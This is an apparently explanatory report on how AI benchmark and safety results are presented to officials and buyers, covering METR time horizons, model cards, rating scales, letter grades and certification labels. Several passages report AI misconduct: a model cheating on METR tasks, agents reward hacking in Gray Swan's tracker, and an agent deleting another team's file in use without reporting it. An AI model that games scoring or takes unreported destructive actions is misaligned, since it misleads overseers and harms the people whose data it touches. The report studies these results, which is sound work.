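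The notice is better placed than most caveats because readers see it next to the data and don't have to open an FAQ. But it only identifies which numbers to distrust, so a regulator who reads that a model's horizon is "above 16 hours, unreliable" still doesn't know whether to plan for 20 hours or 200.

In June, METR couldn't produce a dependable time-horizon figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR said it considered none of these a robust measurement. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon longer than a 40-hour working week, this model would need them unless the cheating was counted as failure. A press release that gave only one of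 the three figures would not give the regulator enough information to decide, even if the figure was calculated correctly.

METR's researcher thinks the trend matters more than any particular model's horizon. The original paper's main result was that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this trend by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

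Equal steps on the time-horizon graph do not always represent equal progress, though readers will naturally assume they do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. This is sensible for specialists, but it gives a hurried official one more thing to interpret.

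METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. Newsroom America reports that the new graph adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

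Newsroom America put this important limitation in its headline but got the doubling time wrong. Its article says the original graph showed task length doubling every four months, when the graph showed it doubling every six to seven. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies task length by 64, while doubling every six and a half months multiplies it by about 13. The four-month figure may come from a later, faster period. METR's researcher says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which means they doubled about every three and a half months. Both rates can be right for their own periods, but readers of the article can't tell that there are two.

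People also use the trend to predict how AI will perform at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared such projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The projections came from a separate index of benchmark scores that others had converted into METR's hours, so the gap isn't a measurement error by METR. But once the result is in hours, readers can't see the extra conversion or tell a projection from a measured horizon.

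Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. METR has acknowledged much of the criticism, at least about the tasks. If the objections are right, a clearer label would help readers understand what METR measured, but it would not make the graph a better guide to office work.

### From science questions to reasoning

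A heading can change what a benchmark score seems to mean. When Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models in 2024, it listed their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, under "Graduate level reasoning". A high score is direct evidence that a model can answer such questions, but the claim that it reasons like a graduate needs more support.

The skilled people from other fields scored far below the experts, though they could presumably reason well too. They lacked training in the subject, which includes a lot of factual knowledge as well as ways of thinking about it. A model could therefore gain many points by knowing more science, and readers couldn't tell from its score how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

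This may not matter to a company that wants help with chemistry, but it could mislead an official who wants a model to apply housing benefit rules, because "graduate-level reasoning" sounds as if it covers any subject. The official could understand the percentage without realising that it refers only to science questions. An evaluator could avoid this by using the heading "difficult science questions", which is just as short and easy to read.

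### Cheating in 0.8% of what

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut to satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. The result is the "share of runs in which the agent cheated", averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

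*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported two days after the launch that GPT-6.2 Astra had gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These were percentages of runs, which the article mistakenly called scenarios. There were 25 scenarios, so each is 4% of the total and no model could have cheated in 0.8% of them. The mistake is easy to overlook because both words sound natural.

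A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 4% average as a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario, but the two pose different risks to a buyer. The first model will cheat constantly if the buyer's work resembles the one bad scenario, and may never cheat otherwise. The second has a small chance of cheating on any task, so the buyer would have to check all its work. An evaluator could separate the two cases by also reporting the number of scenarios in which a model cheated at least once.

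The word "cheat" also covers more than a reader might expect. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An IT manager would see this as an accident with shared data. A reader who sees the word "cheat" and pictures a student copying answers might not think it relevant to their office.

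Faisal did keep other context. He explains that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% rate ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. He also warns that a low rate is "no safety certificate" and mentions that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Retelling therefore doesn't always remove the caveats, since this article kept the margin of error even though it left out the unit.

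*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered the same results for TechRadar under the summary line "The end of reward hacking?" The headline says the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on "complex tasks", but Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary. A manager who read only the headline could conclude that the problem is nearly solved, although another model in the same test cheated in well over half of its runs. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so a buyer with a technical colleague can look up the environment most like their own.

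## Cards, labels and ratings made for non-specialists

Researchers and public bodies have tried publishing results in a fixed format, with the explanation beside the number, so that the results don't lose their context as Gray Swan's percentages did in Faisal's article. Some use short documents called cards, and others turn scores into ratings, letter grades or certification labels. The designers have mostly relied on interviews and expert advice, and few have measured whether these formats help readers use the results better.

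### Model cards

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model's intended use and how the developer evaluated it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For instance, the card for a model that evaluates voter demographics would report its performance separately by race, sex and location. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019. According to Google's *Model Cards*, the company later released a toolkit to help developers compile the information and has since adapted its cards to generative AI.

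Model cards suit a model with one job, such as detecting faces, because the developer can report how often it fails at that job. A language model has so many uses that the card's author must choose a few benchmarks, and a city official may find that none of them resembles the city's work.

In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) propose rewriting model cards for officials. They consider their rewritten description easier for non-technical readers, though insufficient for researchers, and want it to help officials understand enough to ask follow-up questions. They also describe a safety risk connected with a public dataset, where the card gave too little information about the source of the training data, a gap that plainer wording would not have filled.

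Lay readers have taken part in at least two studies of model cards. *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023) examined how effective a card was among non-experts and how they perceived the quality of its information. Perceived quality is a weak measure of how well readers understand a card. In Shen and colleagues' study, for example, readers answered more questions correctly with a flow chart than with a table with plain labels, even though they found the flow chart no easier.

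Crisan and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, compared a standard card with an interactive one that let readers add their own examples. They interviewed 30 people, first experts and then analysts who weren't experts in machine learning. One analyst said that the interactive card made it clear what the model "is supposed to be used for". Participants also liked the warnings and other guidance that the researchers had added after the first round.

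When the analysts described what had helped them, 16 mentioned visual and interactive elements, 15 the option of adding examples, 13 the layout and only 6 the language. These counts may understate the value of plain wording. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, changing the labels on a table improved people's answers more than turning the relabelled table into a chart did. People who think aloud while using a new tool naturally comment on the features they can click. The participants were analysts, and a hospital manager with only ten minutes might never add an example.

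Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, writing about medical AI in *npj Digital Medicine*, want model cards to link to layers of more detailed information. A manager could then read the first page while a statistician followed the links. They also think the cards need to be improved through user testing.

### A card that helped people write better emails

The best evidence for any card comes from a larger study of a different kind of document, the *Impact Assessment Card*, which describes the risks and benefits of a particular use of an AI system. The study compared the card with a full report and collected 235 responses, 65 from AI developers, 65 from compliance experts and 105 from ordinary people. Participants wrote emails based on what they had read. In all three groups, people with the card on average spent less time and wrote better emails.

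People favored the card only modestly. On a usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, while compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. In each group, 58% preferred the card. Asking only about preferences would have missed the improvement in people's work.

Writing a good email requires finding the relevant facts and using them, so the quality of the emails is stronger evidence than a rating of clarity. But it doesn't test decisions, because an official can describe a system's risks well and still buy the wrong system. The card also had little to do with performance scores. Unlike a list of risks, an error rate has to be put into words, and the designer can choose the wrong words.

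### Three notes beside each score

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to present test results. The tool has a research mode for specialists and a default summary mode for regulators and other non-technical readers, both drawing on the same records. If two results for a model differ, research mode shows by how much and which settings differed, such as the temperature, while summary mode gives a caveat in ordinary sentences. Where a setting is missing, the summary displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

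For each benchmark, the summary also has three fixed notes, headed "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". For the science benchmark GPQA, the first could be "difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry", the second could be that guessing alone gets 25%, and the third could be "comparing models' scientific knowledge". An official choosing a model to apply housing benefit rules would see from these notes that the score is weak evidence of how well a model would do that task, which was not clear from the heading "Graduate level reasoning".

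Readers can't tell from the notes whether a score is good. Summary mode shortens the explanation of the scoring rule to one sentence, "Higher scores rank higher". Hsee's students also knew that higher scores were better on Jane's exam, and they still couldn't tell a good score from a bad one. A reader of Evaluation Cards can look up other models' scores, but wouldn't need to if a fourth note gave the usual range.

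The audit by Reuel and colleagues found that nearly every published result lacks some setting needed to repeat the test, so nearly every result would carry a warning. Such a common warning can make an official more cautious about benchmarks in general, but it can't help them choose between two models that both have it.

Interviewees were generally positive about the tool. One policy interviewee called it "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results, and another thought it saved a huge amount of time. These are opinions, mostly from people who work closely with evaluations. Reuel and colleagues plan systematic usability tests but haven't yet reported any.

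Evaluation Cards build on *BenchmarkCards* (2024), a standard format for describing benchmarks. Its designers interviewed ten users about how useful and understandable the descriptions were. All ten had evaluated models themselves, and they averaged five years' experience in AI, so their approval doesn't show how well a procurement officer would understand the descriptions.

### Amsterdam's ratings from 1 to 5

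Reuel and colleagues decided against using letter grades or pass marks to rate how completely developers report their tests. The City of Amsterdam, by contrast, rates the models themselves, because its staff found raw scores hard to interpret. Its published overview of more than 30 language models uses coloured marks to show each model's quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

The overview rates factuality and honesty separately and uses icons to show how strongly a model is biased with respect to age, origin, disability and gender. It gives cost and energy use as actual amounts and labels training data "open", "described" or "closed". There is no overall winner, and the designers hope officials will weigh these factors against each other.

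Ratings can remove differences that don't matter. Of the 31 models in *From Values to Benchmarks*, 27 are rated 4 for simplifying text. An official who wants to simplify letters to residents can see that most models are similar at this and compare their prices. With raw scores, the same official might pay more for a difference that no resident would notice.

They can also create differences. The table shows four models. The factuality score averages three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The honesty score is the share of 530 prompts on which the model responded that it couldn't or shouldn't answer.

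| Model | Factuality score | Factuality rating | Honesty score | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 3 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.14 | 1 |

The two Mistral models get different factuality ratings, 3 and 4, although their scores are only one percentage point apart. The researchers write that a difference of this size is "rarely decision-relevant" for a government. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B are nine points apart but have the same rating.

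A gap of one point could easily be chance. Each of the three tests has 100 questions, and a simple average over all 300 has a margin of error of about five points when the score is near 70%. The city used a method that allows for the difficulty of each question, which should make the estimate more precise, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Suppose an official is choosing between the two Mistral models. Mistral Large 3 scores 1 point higher on factuality and Mistral Small 24B scores 20 points higher on honesty, but each difference appears as one level in the ratings, so the choice looks even. If the city had set the factuality cut-off at 0.69, both models would have been rated 4 on factuality. The smaller model would have looked equally factual and more honest, at about a third of the price.

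Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that readers stop at the simplest distinction that separates their options. If they do, an official who cares most about factuality may choose the option rated 4 over the one rated 3 and never look at honesty. If the cut-off were one point lower, the two would tie on factuality, and the official would have to consider something else. Whoever sets a cut-off can therefore influence which quality decides the purchase, even if every score is correct.

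A mid-scale rating can also sound better than the performance behind it. Mistral Small 24B scored 3 out of 5 for honesty, close to the best in the overview, but it admitted its limits on only 41% of the prompts. An official who took a 3 to mean "adequate" might let residents use the model without supervision. The prompts were designed to require such an admission, so the model would presumably do better on ordinary questions, but the rating doesn't show how much better.

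GPT-5's scores are the best argument for separate ratings. It has the highest factuality score of any model but one of the lowest honesty scores, so an official who saw only a general quality score could miss the risk that it will give wrong answers confidently.

The city's advisory board reviewed the work as it progressed and approved the overview before publication. Its members had also helped choose what the overview should cover, so they poorly represent officials seeing it for the first time. *From Values to Benchmarks* reports no test of how officials choose a model using either the ratings or the raw scores. The researchers warn that the ratings could encourage oversimplified conclusions, and recommend using them to shortlist models, then testing those models on the intended task.

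### Letter grades on a nutrition label

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and other institutions proposed grading models with letters. Their *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests whether chatbots support or harm the people who use them. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in conversations of up to six turns, and another language model judges whether the chatbot showed a particular behaviour, such as encouraging the user to reason independently. An "AI Nutrition Label" summarises the results on 809 behaviours for the public.

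The label groups its grades into two categories, avoiding negative impact and promoting positive impact. In the researchers' example, GPT-5.6 Luna has an overall score of 0.71 and a B-minus, while Claude Sonnet 5 has 0.69 and a C-plus. A parent comparing the two would see a B and a C, although the scores differ by only 0.02.

Those two points depend on how the researchers combined the results. The behaviours come from 26 benchmarks of very different sizes, and the larger ones count for more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated the results with every benchmark counting equally:

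| | Showed helpful behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.3% | 58.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 59.3% | 65.4% |

With this weighting, the two models are level, and no sensible set of cut-offs would give them different grades. Neither weighting is obviously right. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that aggregate results may change with the weights, and treat results for individual benchmarks and behaviours as primary. But the label puts the overall grade at the top, where a hurried reader will look first.

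The detailed grades are more useful because they match particular concerns. Luna gets a B-plus for avoiding toxicity and an F for promoting learning, while Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C and a D-minus. A parent who wants help with a child's homework could tell from the learning grades that neither model is a good tutor, which is hard to guess from an overall B-minus.

Readers know letter grades from school, so they don't have to decide for themselves how to categorize a score, as they do with a bare percentage. But the meaning they learned at school may not match the label's. The label's designers gave a B-minus to a score of 71%, which would earn a C-minus in many American schools. A reader who sees only the letter can't tell how strict the designers were.

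The grades are harder to interpret because the simulated users deliberately pushed the chatbots to behave badly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating the failure rates as estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, but a parent may still conclude from a C for avoiding unsafe advice that a chatbot often gives unsafe advice at home.

The comparison with food labels therefore has limits. A nutrition label typically lists amounts, such as grams of salt, so shoppers with high blood pressure can give salt more weight than other people do. A letter grade combines results using weights that someone else has chosen. ImpactBench lets readers see the details, but they have to look beyond the label to the individual behaviours and conversations.

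Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based the label on principles from psychology and design research. They had experts review samples of the conversations and the automated judgements, which helps show whether the grades are accurate. They report no test of what parents or officials conclude from a grade.

### Safety grades and risk levels

Grades and risk levels give readers the gist of a result, such as "good" or "high risk", without requiring them to interpret a score. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, gives chatbots one of five safety grades from "Poor" to "Excellent" in its AILuminate benchmark. Most of these grades depend on how a system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models. A charity choosing a chatbot for a children's helpline could easily take it to mean "safe enough for us", which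 a comparison with other models can't establish.

Developers also assign risk levels to their own models. In Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, a higher level means a model has more dangerous abilities and needs stricter safeguards. Someone who knows only the name might assume that level 3 is safer than level 2. OpenAI's 2025 framework used "High" and "Critical" for dangerous capabilities, and a buyer could mistake "High capability" for praise. A one-line note that higher levels mean more danger would prevent both mistakes.

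If a developer has committed to certain safeguards at a given level, its managers don't have to work out on release day what a test score implies. But a level based on whether a model could help someone build a weapon is of little use to a buyer who needs to know whether the model will give residents correct information about parking permits.

Who sets the threshold also matters. Amsterdam's researchers chose their own thresholds but were not selling models. A developer has an interest in the outcome at every step when it sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it. The word "High" doesn't show an official whether the score was near the threshold, or whether anyone outside the company checked it.

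### Certification labels

Certification is meant to solve this problem by having someone other than the seller vouch for a product. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposes labels for machine-learning methods that are meant to be understood at a glance, like the washing instructions in clothes. Before a method gets a label, software tests whether it meets its stated guarantees. The paper's two experiments tried out this software on machine-learning methods to check that the labels would be correct, but did not test whether people understand them.

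The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes later interviews with 16 developers, users and interested non-experts about how useful labels of this kind are and how the certifying authority affects trust. This appears to be the study by Fischer and colleagues mentioned earlier, so even the "non-experts" probably knew more about AI than most buyers.

Other research on labels has focused on trust. Fischer and colleagues cite *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, a 2023 study by Nicolas Scharowski, Michaela Benk and colleagues that combined several methods. They also cite research on how certification affects the perceived trustworthiness of AI systems. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed people fictional AI products with graphical or text-based labels about data security and privacy, to find labels that produce justified distrust as well as justified trust.

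A further study by Pfeuffer (2026), presented at a conference in April, examined how trustworthy AI products seem to people. It used invented products, which keeps existing opinions about a brand from affecting the answers but also means that researchers can't check whether people were right to trust a product. A certification label that makes every product seem more trustworthy would do well in a study of trust but could still lead buyers to accept bad products.

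The cut-off problem is worst for pass-or-fail certificates, because they have only two categories. Of two equally good products near the pass mark, one can pass and the other fail by chance. Buyers also can't tell from a missing certificate whether the product failed or its maker never applied.

A certifier could reduce these errors by testing products near the pass mark on more questions and by publishing the names of those that failed. It could also check for misclassification before publishing, as the Massachusetts group did with doctors' practices.

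### Evidence that no label can supply

All of these formats present existing results. Schwartz and Waters find that evidence of everyday use is missing, and collecting it would require new trials, which FRAME plans to run. Participants will carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report when they corrected the output, worked around it or gave up. Scripted conversations will cover the same scenarios without human users. The comparison is meant to show which work an organisation can automate fully and where staff still have to check or correct the system.

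FRAME plans six groups of indicators:

- how many people use a system, how often and for what
- how the system fits into their work, including errors, rework and time spent checking
- how well it works for different groups, such as people who speak other languages or use assistive technology
- early signs of harm in routine use
- value to the organisation, such as faster decisions or fewer complaints
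- longer-term effects on culture and communities

The second group shows why better presentation isn't always enough. Suppose two offices each ask a chatbot 200 questions a week and get 22 faulty answers. In the first office, the chatbot's mistakes are obvious, so staff catch 18 and send out 4. In the second, the mistakes are plausible, so staff catch 6 and send out 16. Both chatbots would get the same rating, letter and certificate because their error rates are the same, and telling them apart would require observing the staff.

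FRAME's evidence will also have gaps, because it will recreate organisations' work with substitute tasks and panels of suitable people, such as nurses, instead of using the organisations' internal data. A hospital will still have to judge whether those tasks resemble its own, though this should be easier than comparing its work with a set of exam questions. Schwartz and Waters haven't yet settled on formulas for the indicators.

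Labels can at least make missing evidence visible. Amsterdam's overview has a question mark under energy use for commercial models such as GPT-5, because the city can't measure what happens in the supplier's data centre. An official who cares about energy can see the gap and ask the supplier about it. A single combined grade would have hidden it.

The table lists what researchers have tested for each format.

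| Format | Source | Who took part | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Bracamonte and colleagues | Non-experts | Effectiveness and perceived quality of the information |
| Interactive model card | Crisan and colleagues | 30 experts and non-expert analysts | Liking, and what people said helped them understand |
| Card on risks and benefits | *Impact Assessment Card* | 235 developers, compliance experts and ordinary people | Liking, time taken and quality of written work |
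| Benchmark description | *BenchmarkCards* | 10 people who had evaluated models | Opinions on usefulness and clarity |
| Evaluation Cards | Reuel and colleagues | Technical and policy interviewees | Liking |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | *From Values to Benchmarks* | The city's advisory board | Approval by the board, with no reader test |
| Letter grades | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | No lay readers | Accuracy of the judgements behind the grades |
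| Labels for AI models | Fischer and colleagues | 16 people with some understanding of AI | Opinions on usefulness and trust |
| Data protection labels | Pfeuffer | People judging invented products | Trust and distrust |
| Indicators of real use | Schwartz and Waters | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
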